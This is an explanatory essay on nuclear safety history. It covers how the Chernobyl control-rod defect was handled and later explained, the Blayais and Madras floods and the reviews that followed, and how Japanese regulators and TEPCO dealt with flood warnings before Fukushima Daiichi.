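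The institute told every RBMK plant that it intended to introduce this limit, but the limit never appeared in the operating procedures. INSAG concluded in the IAEA volume that "apparently the matter was forgotten." The procedures for Chernobyl Units 3 and 4 are dated 1984, the same year as the letter, so they offered a natural opportunity to include the limit.

No document explains the omission, but the Soviet commission's findings suggest some reasons. A plant could not make important decisions about its reactors without the agreement of the designers, the Kurchatov Institute and the regulator. When the designers announced that they planned to introduce a limit, the plants may have waited for them to do so. Yet the designers were not responsible for running the reactors, and had less to lose if the limit was never introduced.

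Explaining the limit honestly would also have been awkward. Soviet safety rules required the emergency system to stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably whenever an operator pressed the button. Instructing operators to arrange the rods so that the button worked would have meant admitting that the design broke this requirement. The commission thought people would have seen such an instruction as unlawfully shifting the reactor's protection from its equipment to its staff.

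Whatever the reason, operators went on treating the ORM only as a way to keep the power evenly spread. This is especially striking at Chernobyl, because the plant had received the letter and engineers had measured the effect on one of its own reactors. Some people there presumably knew about the effect, but the operators' instructions did not cover it.

The recommendation would not have made the reactor safe in any case. According to the commission, operators could have followed it and still had an ORM of only 3 to 5 rods. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If 150 rods are fully withdrawn and the other 61 are inserted half a metre, a fourteenth of the height of the core, those 61 are equivalent to about four fully inserted rods. That is lower than the margin of 6 to 8 rods at Unit 4 just before it exploded, and far below the 15 that the existing rules required.

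Half a metre was also too little to remove the defect. A rod in that position still had 0.75 metres of water under its displacer, and would push that water out during a scram. Its absorber had a head start of just over a second over a rod at the top. The commission accepted that limiting the number of fully withdrawn rods would have reduced the danger. But the letter's greatest value might have been in telling operators that the top position was dangerous, which required an explanation as well as a number.

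### The conditions that were never supposed to occur

In the IAEA volume, INSAG gives a further reason for the inaction. There was apparently a widespread belief that the conditions that made the rods dangerous would never arise. Those conditions arose "in almost every detail" on 26 April 1986.

Nearly all of Unit 4's rods were at the top. Xenon had suppressed the reaction in the middle of the core, so power peaked in both the upper and lower halves. The halves were running almost independently, so absorbers entering at the top had little immediate effect on the bottom. The void coefficient was strongly positive, partly because about three quarters of the fuel was from the first load and was well used. The water entering the core was about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam.

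Several of these conditions had the same cause, a reduction in power. When operators reduce the power of an RBMK, they have to withdraw rods to make up for the xenon, which leaves more columns of water under the displacers. The xenon also collects most strongly in the middle of the core, which leaves the power concentrated at the top and bottom. Low power also brings the incoming water closer to boiling, because a smaller amount of cool water returns from the turbines. The fuel condition was also predictable, since every RBMK reached it as its first load burned up. Estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results would therefore have greatly understated the chance of them occurring together.

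The Soviet commission described how a reactor could reach a similar state without any mistake by its staff. Suppose an RBMK was running at full power with an ORM of 26, and the automatic protection reduced its power to 200 to 300 megawatts. The procedures allowed this and set no limit on how long the reactor could stay at that power. After about an hour, xenon could lower the ORM to less than 15. Shutting the reactor down at that point, automatically or by hand, could have repeated the disaster.

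There is also some evidence that the effect had already occurred at working reactors. Dyatlov says that operators had sometimes noticed warnings of high or rapidly rising power just after a scram. Nobody could explain the warnings, so people treated them as false alarms. The detectors that set them off had no recorder, and the ones that did have a recorder responded too slowly to show a brief surge. The Soviet commission quotes a similar complaint from a Kurchatov Institute report, which accused the Ministry of Power of paying too little attention to repeated unusual signals after scrams. Dyatlov thought that the country had come close to disaster several times without knowing it.

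If these signals were real, one likely reason that none of the earlier surges destroyed a reactor is that the outcome depended heavily on the exact state of the core. In one set of calculations for the night of the disaster, varying the initial distribution of power by up to 20 per cent changed the peak from 31 to 64 times the starting power. The number of fuel assemblies damaged beyond the critical point ranged from 5 to 40. Operators could therefore have carried out many scrams with the same defective rods and seen nothing worse than a puzzling signal.

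### The Soviet account in Vienna

At the Vienna meeting in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators, citing an extremely improbable combination of rule violations. INSAG repeated their account in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1, and praised their presentation as "frank and open".

In that version, the operators deliberately withdrew most of the rods and switched off important safety systems. Steam then began to raise the power, and someone tried to shut the reactor down by hand. According to INSAG-1's summary of events, the attempt failed because the rods had too far to travel and were too slow. The summary does not mention that the rods could have made the surge worse.

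Experts in Moscow had been discussing that possibility for months. V. P. Volkov led the Kurchatov Institute's research group on RBMK safety. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, he told the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the rods and the void coefficient had caused the accident. Aleksandrov was also the RBMK project's scientific head. Volkov wrote to the country's leaders a week later. At the end of May, experts from the Ministry of Power also listed the "fundamentally faulty design" of the rods among the causes.

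In June, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a government science council that considered the causes of the accident. According to the Soviet commission in the IAEA volume, the council paid too little attention to calculations that pointed to the design, and blamed the accident entirely on staff errors. Aleksandrov was in effect presiding over a judgement on his own reactor. This helps to explain why the account in Vienna left out the evidence about the rods, though it does not show that he acted dishonestly.

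Later that year the Kurchatov Institute compared 13 possible explanations, including sabotage, a burst pipe and a hydrogen explosion, with the recorded data. Twelve contradicted the data, leaving only the effect of the displacers. The institute's report still kept the official statement that violations by staff were the primary cause, and added only that defects in the reactor and its rods had emerged as a result.

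Analysts outside the Soviet Union found the problem by trying to reproduce the accident. Some could not get a power surge as large as the reported one from steam alone, so they looked for another source of reactivity and suggested the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect publicly at another conference in Vienna in 1987, nearly four years after the measurements at Ignalina.

### How INSAG revised its account

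The new information led INSAG to publish a revised report, INSAG-7, in 1992. INSAG had earlier described several of the staff's actions as violations, and now accepted that some were not. For example, the Soviet experts had said that the rules prohibited continuous operation below 700 megawatts. There was no such rule, though INSAG thought there should have been.

INSAG-7 corrected INSAG-1's account of an automatic system that would have scrammed the reactor when both turbines stopped. The operators had blocked this system, and INSAG-1 said that it would have saved the reactor. INSAG-7 concluded that the scram might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier. Normal procedures also required the operators to block the system at such low power.

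INSAG still criticised the staff, both for changing the test as they went along and for leaving the rods in positions that it thought would have weakened the emergency system even without the design defect. The second criticism is fair, because rods at the very top take time to have much effect in any design. But the defect made the emergency system begin by raising the power, which is very different from acting slowly.

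INSAG called inserting the rods the most likely final step in the disaster, but did not rule out other explanations. Steam had probably added some reactivity as the pumps slowed, and a failing pump or a burst fuel channel could have started a very similar accident.

### The dispute over the last seconds

The Soviet commission went further than INSAG and concluded that pressing the emergency button had set off the accident. The test began at 1:23:04 a.m., when the staff closed the turbine's steam valves. An engineer pressed the button 36 seconds later, for reasons the commission could not establish. The commission judged that nothing in the reactor's readings had required anyone to intervene before then. A signal recorded until ten seconds before the engineer pressed the button shows that the power was not increasing. Alarms for high and rapidly rising power went off three seconds after the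 button was pressed.

Dyatlov said that there was no emergency. By his account, the work was finished, the control room was calm and the staff wanted to shut the reactor down. He therefore rejected INSAG's description of the scram as a contributory factor and insisted that it had caused the explosion. He also said that cancelling the test at the last moment would have made no difference, presumably because the staff would still have had to shut the reactor down. The commission similarly thought that, from about half past midnight, nobody could have used the emergency system without damaging the core, although further studies would have to confirm this.

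The working group was less sure that the rods were enough by themselves. In all three of its computer models, in the IAEA volume, reactivity falls for about a second after the button is pressed, then rises as the reaction moves to the bottom of the core. Power peaks at only 3.5 times its starting level in the design institute's model, but at about 9 and 80 times in the other two. None of the models reproduces the alarms three seconds after the button was pressed, and some researchers concluded that something else must have added reactivity, such as boiling at the bottom of the core or a leak.

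Dyatlov attributed the timing problem to the plant's computer, which recorded events only to the nearest second, so an apparent gap of three seconds could have been almost four. He thought this was enough to bring the models into line with the record. His explanation is reasonable, but it cannot settle the matter while the models' estimates of the surge differ more than twentyfold. Both parties also had a stake in the size of the surge, since the low estimate favored the design institute and a high one favored Dyatlov.

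Dyatlov's claim about boiling was better supported. INSAG thought that water had begun to boil at or near the bottom of the core before the accident, which would have made the reactor very unstable. Dyatlov said that boiling at such low power began at the very top. The Soviet commission also found steam only in the upper part of the core, though it agreed that the nearly boiling water made the lower part more vulnerable once the power began to rise.

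His defence of the staff, however, leaves out how the missing rods affected the scram. He admits that the staff let the ORM fall to 8 when the limit was 15, but argues that this hardly mattered. By his calculation, the missing seven rods increased the reactivity that steam could add by 0.14 percentage points, when the reactor's design already accounted for 2.5 to 3. But in the design institute's calculations, a scram at 15 rods lowers reactivity slightly in the first seconds, whereas a scram at 7 raises it. The low margin may well have made the emergency system destructive rather than just weak.

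The commission's account fits the evidence best. The displacers probably started the surge, and the positive void coefficient then turned it into an explosion as the water boiled. How much each contributed is uncertain, and the reactor might have survived either defect alone that night. Dyatlov thought that in other circumstances either could have caused an accident by itself.

### The repairs after the disaster

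The Soviet authorities announced their main technical measures less than a month and a half after the explosion, more than two months before the meeting in Vienna. The Soviet commission lists these measures in the IAEA volume and points out that they did not fit an official explanation that blamed only the staff.

| Feature | Before the disaster | Announced within six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest position of the long rods | Fully withdrawn | 1.2 metres inside the core |
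| Additional absorbers | None required | 30, later raised to 80 |
| ORM in normal operation | 26 to 30 rods | 43 to 48 rods |
| Lowest permitted ORM | 15 rods | 30 rods |
| Short rods | 21 | 32 |
| Time between ORM calculations | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

Lowering the rods' highest position dealt most directly with the positive scram effect. With a rod 1.2 metres inside the core, only about 5 centimetres of water remained under the displacer. The engineers did not need new rods, because they could adjust the switches that stopped the existing ones on their way up. The drawback was that rods left in the core absorb neutrons that could otherwise help to produce power. The start-up commissions had already proposed a limit on withdrawing the rods in 1983, and the quick introduction of this one suggests that engineering difficulties had not caused the delay.

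Replacing the rods took longer. The new design had a longer absorber and no column of water at the bottom. According to Dyatlov, engineers had prepared a new rod by December 1984, sixteen months before the disaster. Plants also received the faster shutdown system that the Kurchatov Institute had wanted since 1976. Operators got a display of the ORM in the control room and needed two keys to bypass the emergency protection. The revised instructions prohibited steady operation below 700 megawatts.

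Dyatlov found the higher ORM an odd way to make a reactor safer. Operators had to keep 43 to 48 rods' worth of absorption in the core and could not let it fall below 30, so they had about 15 rods to work with, much as before. He thought the authorities had chosen this because the 80 additional absorbers were not enough and more would not fit without giving up fuel channels. INSAG was concerned about the richer fuel used to offset the absorbers. A plant could also use it to keep each load in the reactor longer, which would raise the void coefficient again and undo part of the safety gain.

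## The floods at Blayais in 1999 and Madras in 2004

The RBMK's flaws were specific to one Soviet design, so operators of other reactors had little reason to worry about them. Flooding threatens far more plants, because most stand beside the water they use for cooling. In 1999 a flood disabled safety equipment at Blayais in France, and in 2004 a tsunami did the same at Madras in India. No fuel melted at either plant, partly because both still had electricity.

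### The dyke EDF had planned to raise

The Blayais plant has four 900-megawatt pressurised water reactors. It stands on marshland beside the Gironde estuary, 50 kilometres north-west of Bordeaux. An earth dyke faced with rocks surrounded the site. The dyke rose to 5.2 metres above the French reference sea level on the estuary side and 4.75 metres on the other sides, while the ground inside was at 4.5 metres.

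The plant's operator, Électricité de France (EDF), originally prepared for water 5.02 metres high, a figure it got by adding the highest tide to a storm surge estimated from decades of water-level records. In 1998 EDF recalculated the level as 5.46 metres, which was higher than the dyke. It planned to raise the dyke to 5.7 metres in 2000, but then postponed the work to 2002. IPSN, the institute that advised the French nuclear regulator, gives this history in its *Rapport sur l'inondation du site du Blayais*, written within weeks of the flood. On 29 November 1999 the regional authorities wrote to EDF asking for an explanation. When the flood came four weeks later, EDF had understood this part of the problem and decided to act, but had not yet raised the dyke.

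On the evening of 27 December, a storm with winds of 180 to 200 kilometres an hour drove water up the estuary and raised waves. The tide was unremarkable, rating 77 on a French scale on which the highest tides reach 120. In *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants*, Vial and Rebour (2007), of the French institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety (IRSN), estimated the waves at 1.5 to 2 metres. They wrote that the plant's original designers had not considered such waves arriving when the estuary was already high.

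The waves probably explain most of the flooding. The nearest gauge recorded a maximum of 4.46 metres, well below the top of the dyke, before the storm disabled it. But marks at the plant showed that water had passed over obstacles 5 to 5.3 metres high. Waves also shifted the dyke's protective rocks and wore down its top. The storm exposed an error in addition to the one EDF's recalculation had found. A dyke of 5.7 metres would have kept out more water, though perhaps not all of it.

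### How the water reached the pumps

The flood was shallow above ground, but water poured into an underground gallery for pipes and cables that ran almost all the way round the reactor buildings. Judging by the branches it left on the gates, the water was about 30 centimetres deep in the north-west corner of the site, and it stayed on the site for about two hours. It entered the gallery through access holes and gaps beside bent metal covers, at a rate that IPSN put at 20,000 to 40,000 cubic metres an hour. The plant later pumped out about 90,000 cubic metres.

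According to Vial and Rebour, the rising water burst open a fire door between the gallery and Unit 1's electrical building. From there it spread into Unit 2's electrical building. It also ran through openings around pipes into the basements of both units' fuel buildings, which housed emergency pumps. Units 3 and 4 stayed almost dry because of how their trenches and galleries were laid out.

| System | Purpose | What the flood disabled |
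|---|---|---|
| Essential service water | Uses estuary water to cool reactor equipment and, after shutdown, the system that removes decay heat | Two of Unit 1's four pumps |
| Low-pressure safety injection | Puts water into the reactor if a pipe breaks | Both pumps in each of Units 1 and 2 |
| Containment spray | Cools the building around the reactor after an accident | Both pumps in each of Units 1 and 2 |
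| Electrical switchboards | Distribute power within the plant | Some boards, indirectly, through water in cable rooms |

The losses are an example of common-cause failure. The pumps for safety injection and containment spray all stood at the bottom of the fuel buildings, and EDF treated all eight as completely unavailable. The service-water pumps, however, formed two independent pairs, or trains, and the water flooded the motors of only one pair in Unit 1. Any one of the remaining pumps was enough on its own.

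At about 7.30 p.m. the storm also cut the auxiliary grid connection to all four units and the main connection to Units 2 and 4. Those two reactors shut down automatically and drew power from their diesel generators until the main line came back at about 10.20 p.m. The main line to Units 1 and 3 never failed. The IAEA's *Detailed Description of Relevant Operating Experience* notes that very few of the plant's drainage pumps had an emergency power supply, so a complete grid failure would have made it harder to remove the water.

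The staff were also slow to recognise the flood. At 10 p.m. an alarm in Unit 4's control room signalled high water in the estuary. The staff apparently thought the procedure they were already following for the loss of grid power covered the alarm. Their instructions required them to tell the other units, but they do not seem to have done so. IPSN thought a warning would have led Unit 1's operators to shut down earlier, leaving less decay heat to remove later in the night. Fallen trees and flooded roads blocked access to the site until about 2 a.m. The plant called in its emergency teams at 3 a.m., and activated the appropriate level of its emergency plan only at 9 a.m., when the regulator asked it to.

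### Why the cores stayed cool

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. After a shutdown, operators can remove decay heat by keeping the steam generators filled and letting the steam carry the heat away. At Blayais, the emergency feedwater system kept them filled. Any one of its three pumps, two electric and one driven by steam, was enough, and the system showed no sign of failing. By late morning on 28 December, the decay heat had fallen to about 15 megawatts.

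The safety injection and spray pumps were there for worse situations, such as a broken pipe. IPSN estimated that morning that if the emergency feedwater had failed too, Unit 1's operators would have had more than ten hours to act before the core melted. The emergency feedwater did not fail, and ten hours is a substantial time in which to repair a pump or connect another.

The ten hours overstate the plant's safety margin, because the flood had also disabled the spray pumps. Without them, the plant could not have removed decay heat through the spray system's heat exchangers in an accident. One safety injection pump and one spray pump in each unit were working again on 4 January, a week after the flood, but engineers had not yet fully tested them. If a pipe had broken during that week, neither unit would have had its usual defence.

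### The French reassessment

France rated the Blayais flood at level 2 on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. EPTA's *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations* (2000) describes a parliamentary review by the deputy Claude Birraux between January and April 2000. Birraux did not wait for the experts' final conclusions, because he thought the plants had to adopt some recommendations at once. EDF's first task was to restore the damaged dyke before the spring tides due on 21 January.

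IPSN quickly checked France's 19 nuclear sites and found that only three met the existing flood rule with wide margins. At six, including Blayais, the ground under the reactor buildings was lower than the design flood level. Two stood beside canals whose water was higher than the site. The remaining eight were high enough, but IPSN wanted to check whether water could get in below ground.

The full reassessment took years. The 1984 rule had covered river floods, dam failures, tides, storm surges and tsunamis. EDF and the safety authorities added eight more causes of flooding, including wind-driven waves, heavy rain, rising groundwater and burst cooling-tower basins, and considered which causes could occur together. According to Vial and Rebour, ten sites were at risk of flooding around the reactors, nine could lose grid power and eight could be cut off from outside help. Debris could block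 the cooling-water intake at any site. In December 2003, a flood on the Rhône carried debris towards the intakes of the plants along the river.

EDF sealed openings that could let water reach essential underground equipment, and built or strengthened dykes and walls at exposed sites. All but two coastal sites received a flood warning system. The warnings come in stages, giving staff time to close doors, install mobile pumps, fill fuel and water tanks and finally shut down the reactors. Revised procedures covered emergencies at several reactors at once, and the simultaneous loss of the grid and the ultimate heat sink. This response was much broader than raising the dyke at Blayais, because EDF treated the flood as evidence about every French plant.

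But the work was incomplete when the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi. The French regulator, ASN, reassessed the country's plants after that accident. It concluded in its *Complementary safety assessments* that the review of flood risk, finished in 2007, could give the plants a high level of protection. It then ordered EDF to complete the resulting works by 2014. ASN's inspectors found that several sites needed to manage their watertight barriers better. EDF also had to finish a review of blocked water intakes, begun after an incident at the Cruas plant in 2009.

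ASN's most worrying finding was that some floods slightly above the level the plants had to withstand could cause a total loss of electrical power. Twelve years after Blayais, some French plants therefore still had little margin against the kind of failure that destroyed Fukushima Daiichi.

ASN did not publish the new flood guide until April 2013, more than 13 years after the flood. According to *Un nouveau guide sur la protection des installations nucléaires contre l'inondation* (2014), the guide defines 11 flood situations, each with a target probability of one in 10,000 a year. The old rule relied on river floods and surges expected once in 1,000 years, usually combined with another rare event such as the highest tide. French experts had thought the available records too short to estimate anything rarer, so they knew the combinations were less likely than one in 1,000 a year but not by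 how much. Over 40 years of operation, a yearly chance of one in 1,000 adds up to about 4 per cent, and one in 10,000 to about 0.4 per cent.

### The tsunami at Madras

The Madras Atomic Power Station is at Kalpakkam, on India's south-east coast near Chennai. It has two heavy-water reactors of 220 megawatts each. A tunnel about half a kilometre long carries seawater to a pump house on the shore. On 26 December 2004, an earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean. Unit 2 was running that morning, and Unit 1 was in a long shutdown while engineers replaced its coolant channels.

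Prabir Basu, an official of India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB), gave a timeline at a workshop two months later (Basu 2005, *Tsunami of 26th December 2004*). He reported that the first wave arrived at 9.10 a.m. and raised the water in the pump house to about 1.9 metres above the floor. By 9.14 the pumps that cooled the turbine's condenser had stopped, along with all but one of the "process" seawater pumps, which cool the plant's other equipment. The reactor shut down automatically a minute later and was cold by 10.20.

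The emergency seawater pumps were on the same floor of the pump house, so the water covered them too. This was the same mistake as in the basements at Blayais.

The one surviving pump cooled the plant for the first few hours, then stopped working when debris from the tsunami clogged the screen that filtered its water. Staff also used the fire-fighting water system to cool Unit 1 and other equipment. Because a seawater pump can survive the wave and still fail later, the number of pumps running just after a tsunami is a poor measure of safety.

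The main buildings narrowly stayed dry. According to Basu's figures, the water peaked at 4.46 metres above mean sea level, 11 centimetres below the ground at the reactor and turbine buildings, which stood at 4.57 metres. The water level at the buildings may have differed somewhat from the level at the pump house, but water did cover roads beside the turbine building.

The grid supply never failed, although staff ran the diesel generators as a precaution. *Lessons unlearned in Japan before 2011* (Sugimoto, 2015) seems to contradict this, quoting an activist who said the plant had no power and no phones that day. Phone links were badly damaged and the staff township lost electricity until the following evening, so the activist may have been describing conditions around the plant. The IAEA's account of the reactors' own supply is more detailed, and fits the fact that one electric seawater pump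 kept running.

### How India had ruled tsunamis out

Less than three years earlier, India's nuclear regulator, the AERB, had written in *Design Basis Flood for Nuclear Power Plants at Coastal Sites* (2002) that tsunamis "need not be considered" when setting flood levels for coastal plants. It reasoned that past tsunamis on the Indian coast had reached about 2.5 metres at most and that the storm surges it already required plants to withstand were always higher, so a plant safe from cyclones would also be safe from tsunamis.

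Outlook India's *DAE*, a critical magazine article about the Department of Atomic Energy, quotes a cruder version from another siting document: "In India, tsunamis and seiches do not occur." (A seiche is a standing wave in an enclosed body of water.) This was false. Basu listed several earlier tsunamis on Indian coasts, and the AERB's 1990 seismic guide had specified tsunami heights of 2.5 to 3 metres. The claim that storm surges were always worse was more reasonable, and French regulators made a similar assumption in their 1984 rule.

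Still, the AERB had based its tsunami heights on only four events since 1881, and the figures were uncertain. Basu's slides give heights of 11 to 11.5 metres in Kutch, in western India, for a 1945 tsunami, but the data behind the AERB's rules listed no more than 2 metres for the same event. The comparison with cyclones also covered only the height of the water. Forecasters can usually predict a cyclone early enough for operators to prepare, but at Madras nearly all the seawater pumps had stopped within four minutes of the first wave.

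In a review after Fukushima, AERB (2011) noted that the 2004 flood had stayed below the estimated design level for the site. If that is right, a flood within the design basis submerged the emergency seawater pumps. The IAEA concluded from Madras that a flood above the design basis can cause common-cause failures. A more worrying conclusion is that a plant whose main buildings are protected up to the design flood level can still lose its heat sink in a lower flood.

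Arun Bapat, a seismologist, told Outlook India that in 1987 he had described the proposed Kudankulam plant, further down the coast, as vulnerable to tsunamis, and that the department had ignored him. This is weak evidence about Madras, because he said it after the flood and was talking about a different plant. But in 1999, before the AERB issued its guide, he and Tad Murty, a Canadian tsunami expert, published a paper arguing that coastal planners could not ignore tsunamis, however rare they were.

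### What India repaired

The AERB inspected Madras on 29 December, and Unit 2 was running again within a week of the tsunami. According to the IAEA, a detailed review then recommended several changes:

- a tsunami warning system and better communications
- stronger protection against waves, and emergency procedures for floods at coastal sites
- moving some equipment above the highest flood level, including diesel-driven fire pumps
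- mobile, air-cooled power supplies and battery-operated instruments
- revised design rules for coastal plants.

These recommendations were sensible, and some covered problems that the flood at Madras had not caused. The list included power supplies that could work without seawater cooling, even though the plant had not lost its electricity. At Fukushima Daiichi, an air-cooled diesel generator later saved Units 5 and 6.

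It is less clear how much of this India had finished by 2011. In a review that year, the AERB wrote that Indian plants had incorporated the lessons of Madras. But it also recommended that heavy-water plants move the starter batteries of their fire-water pumps higher, and suggested air-cooled generators and portable power packs as additional protection. These recommendations suggest that the lessons of Madras had not fully spread to other plants, though they do not prove that Madras itself had done nothing, since they covered plants across the country.

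The two old boiling-water reactors at Tarapur, on the west coast, were a particular concern because some of their emergency power equipment was below the revised flood level. A flood could therefore have caused a station blackout, after which passive cooling would have lasted about eight hours without more water. The operator told the AERB that it had arranged an interim way to add water.

The tsunami rules had also changed only partly. The AERB began simulating tsunamis from the largest earthquakes it thought possible, and required such a study for new reactors at Kudankulam. But its reviewers noted in 2011 that the heights in the existing guide still came from data collected before 1990. Provisional simulations gave median heights of 6 to 8 metres above mean sea level at Kalpakkam, well above the ground level of the Madras reactors there. The AERB expected to raise the site's design flood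 level and to consider changes to the plant. It later replaced its 1990 siting code with a revised one, which is also used in periodic reviews of existing plants.

### How other countries heard about the floods

Unlike the Soviet ministry after the Leningrad accident, the French and Indian authorities told other countries about the floods. IPSN sent a first account of the Blayais flood abroad in early 2000 through the Incident Reporting System, which safety authorities use to exchange information about events. French and German specialists presented the results of their flood reviews at a conference in Paris in 2001. The IAEA confirms that an international report also covered the Madras flood.

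The reports from India made the Madras flood sound less important than the one at Blayais. Basu told the workshop in February 2005 that the tsunami had an insignificant effect on the plant, although his slides recorded that the emergency pumps were submerged. Nuclear Engineering International reported both the flooding of the pump house and the operator's statement that Madras was "unharmed". IAEA's *Risks to Nuclear Reactors Scrutinized in Tsunami's Wake* (2005) announced a rating of zero on the event scale, meaning no safety significance, and UN News' *UN convenes scientists to study nuclear power plant risks from natural disasters* (2005) repeated the rating.

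The reactor shut down safely and released no radioactivity, so a low rating was a defensible description of the harm. But the plant had lost nearly all of its seawater pumps within minutes, and then lost the last one to debris. This made the rating a misleading guide to which events deserved study, and someone sorting foreign events by rating could easily have put Madras aside.

The IAEA also announced that about 3.5 cubic metres of seawater and mud had entered the construction pit of a new reactor next door. This figure is hard to believe, because Basu had reported that some 200 workers in the pit fled to higher ground and that one person died.

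Even so, the IAEA held an international workshop on flooding at Kalpakkam from 29 August to 2 September 2005, together with the AERB and the plant's operator. Akira Omoto, the agency's director of nuclear power, said beforehand that some coastal plants "may need to take a renewed look at this external hazard".

The IAEA's *International Workshop on External Flooding Hazards at Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (2005) lists 81 participants, including 34 from 15 countries other than India. Japan had the largest foreign group, with ten people. They included Toshiaki Sakai of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, and three people from the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which supported the country's regulator. The programme included a talk by Vial on the Blayais flood and one by a colleague on the French repairs. The list is dated three days before the workshop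 opened, so it shows who was due to attend, but not who heard each talk.

The Japanese participants came partly to teach. The IAEA said Japan would provide guidance because it had developed methods for protecting reactors against tsunamis, and Sakai's talk was about the Japanese method of evaluating tsunamis. This was reasonable given Japan's experience, but it may have encouraged them to see Madras more as a place that needed their expertise than as evidence about their own plants.

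Japanese specialists studied both floods in 2006, and the workshop list includes the tsunami scientist Kenji Satake and people from four Japanese power companies, so a complete failure of communication cannot explain what happened later at Fukushima Daiichi. But the experience of Sugimoto, a Japanese researcher, is good evidence that the news from Madras did not spread widely. She worked at the Japanese embassy in Jakarta after the tsunami and heard nothing about the Indian plant, and she thought few media outside India had covered it. She later asked why Japan's tsunami scientists had not learned from Madras.

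### The long blackout that neither flood caused

Both floods showed that water could disable several safety systems at once, but neither cut off all AC power, so operators at both plants could still run pumps, read instruments and see what they were doing.

| | Blayais, Units 1 and 2 | Madras, Unit 2 | Fukushima Daiichi, Units 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | Unit 2 lost its main line for about three hours | Never failed | Lost in the earthquake |
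| Emergency diesels | Worked when needed | Ran as a precaution | Lost in the flood |
| Pumps drawing cooling water | Unit 1 lost two of four | One kept running, then clogged | All lost |
| Result | Cores stayed cool | Core stayed cool | All three cores melted |

The experience in the first two columns could not show what would happen if a flood also reached the diesels and switchboards. Someone could still find it reassuring, because backup equipment had worked and the staff had had time to improvise. But at Blayais the water had already disabled some switchboards, which made such a flood easier to imagine.

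French specialists considered part of the combination before 2011. Vial and Rebour wrote that a flood could affect several reactors and cut off both outside power and the ultimate heat sink. Plants could still rely on their diesels then. After Fukushima, ASN found that French requirements did not yet cover a very long loss of electricity or cooling water at every reactor on a site.

India had already had a station blackout in 1993, when a turbine-hall fire at the Narora plant left Unit 1 without alternating current for 17 hours. Heavy-water reactors of this type can circulate water through the core without pumps, because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. Diesel-driven pumps, which needed no electricity, kept the steam generators supplied with water, and the core stayed cool. This suggested that plants of the same design could withstand a blackout if their diesel pumps stayed dry, but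 it did not test a flooded site. In 2011 the AERB's safety analyses for these reactors still covered only the first 24 hours of a blackout, and it asked for them to be extended.

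## What Japan knew about flooding at Fukushima Daiichi before 2011

After the Madras flood, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), ran a study group on what flooding would do to Japanese plants. The group ran from January to July 2006 and included NISA's technical support body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES). It discussed the seawater pumps that failed at Madras and an American plant's vulnerability to floods starting inside its buildings. Japan's power companies, including TEPCO, attended as observers.

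### The study group of 2006

The group worked out what would fail if water rose to one metre above the ground around the buildings and stayed there. It did not try to predict a flood. According to TEPCO's *Study Group on Flooding and actions taken in response* (2012), the water would get in through openings and submerge equipment such as the power generators. At Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 5, where the ground stood at 13 metres, the assumed water level was 14 metres. The Japan Times reported in 2012 that, according to a paper of August 2006, the participants had concluded that a 14-metre tsunami could send seawater into the turbine buildings and disable power equipment.

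The assumed water level was close to the level reached in 2011. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report (Interim Report)* gives that level as 13 to 14.5 metres around Units 5 and 6. Around Units 1 to 4, where the ground was three metres lower, the water was 1.5 to 5.5 metres deep.

TEPCO replied after the accident that the group had assumed the one-metre level without considering how likely such a tsunami was. The company argued that if you assume the buildings are standing in water, you will inevitably find that the equipment inside them fails. This is partly fair, since nobody in the group had claimed that a 14-metre tsunami was coming. But the group had found out what a flood would do, which is worth knowing even if a flood is unlikely. Engineers call this kind of result a cliff-edge effect, where going slightly past a limit suddenly makes things much worse. A plant can lose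 all its power from one extra metre of water, so its owner needs to be very sure how high the water could reach.

NISA followed up with a request to the power companies' federation, but only orally. Its officials said companies could keep estimating tsunamis with the industry's standard method. They warned that a higher tsunami could disable the emergency seawater pumps and damage reactor cores, and said plants with little margin should consider specific measures. They also told the federation to inform the companies' top managers.

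TEPCO later stressed that NISA had spoken only about the pumps and not about flooded buildings. This distinction matters less than it seems, because flooding the pumps alone could cut Fukushima Daiichi off from its ultimate heat sink and stop most of its emergency power supply. The pumps stood on low ground by the shore, at 4 metres. They also cooled most of the emergency diesel generators (Acton and Hibbs, 2012, *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*).

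TEPCO said it passed NISA's request to the general manager of its division for nuclear power and plant siting. Tsunehisa Katsumata, the company's president in 2006, told a parliamentary inquiry in 2012 that he never received the information, and that management might have acted on it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but TEPCO's account does not contradict him, because it mentions nobody above the general manager.

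TEPCO then checked the plant with the standard method and concluded that it was safe. It also began studying better waterproofing for the emergency seawater pumps. The IAEA found that TEPCO's staff had meanwhile decided the Madras flood needed no further evaluation because it was rated zero on the international scale.

### A seawater leak inside the plant

Fukushima Daiichi had a small flood in 1991, when a pipe broke in a turbine hall and seawater entered a room that housed part of the emergency power supply. The IAEA thinks this should have shown TEPCO that its emergency diesels were vulnerable to flooding, but the company took no action.

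This was a precursor event rather than a forecast, but it was easy to treat as a plumbing fault. A maintenance department could replace the pipe and reasonably consider its job done, even though water could still reach the generator rooms by other routes.

In August of the same year, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the guidelines that NISA applied, revised its design rules. Under the new version, designers still did not have to consider a long station blackout. The reasoning, quoted in *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* (Miyasaka, 2021), was that staff could restore the power lines or repair the emergency supply. In practice, a plant had to cope with a blackout for at least 30 minutes.

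That expectation is sensible if one generator refuses to start on an ordinary day, but much less so if seawater has filled the generator room, because the flooding also prevents people from repairing the equipment.

In 1993, a working group of the commission returned to the subject and judged a blackout less likely in Japan than abroad because the country's power supply was so reliable. But it noted that the United States and France required plants to prepare for longer blackouts, and it recommended training and a separate risk calculation for every plant. Miyasaka, a former researcher at Japan's atomic energy institute, writes that these comments "were completely forgotten".

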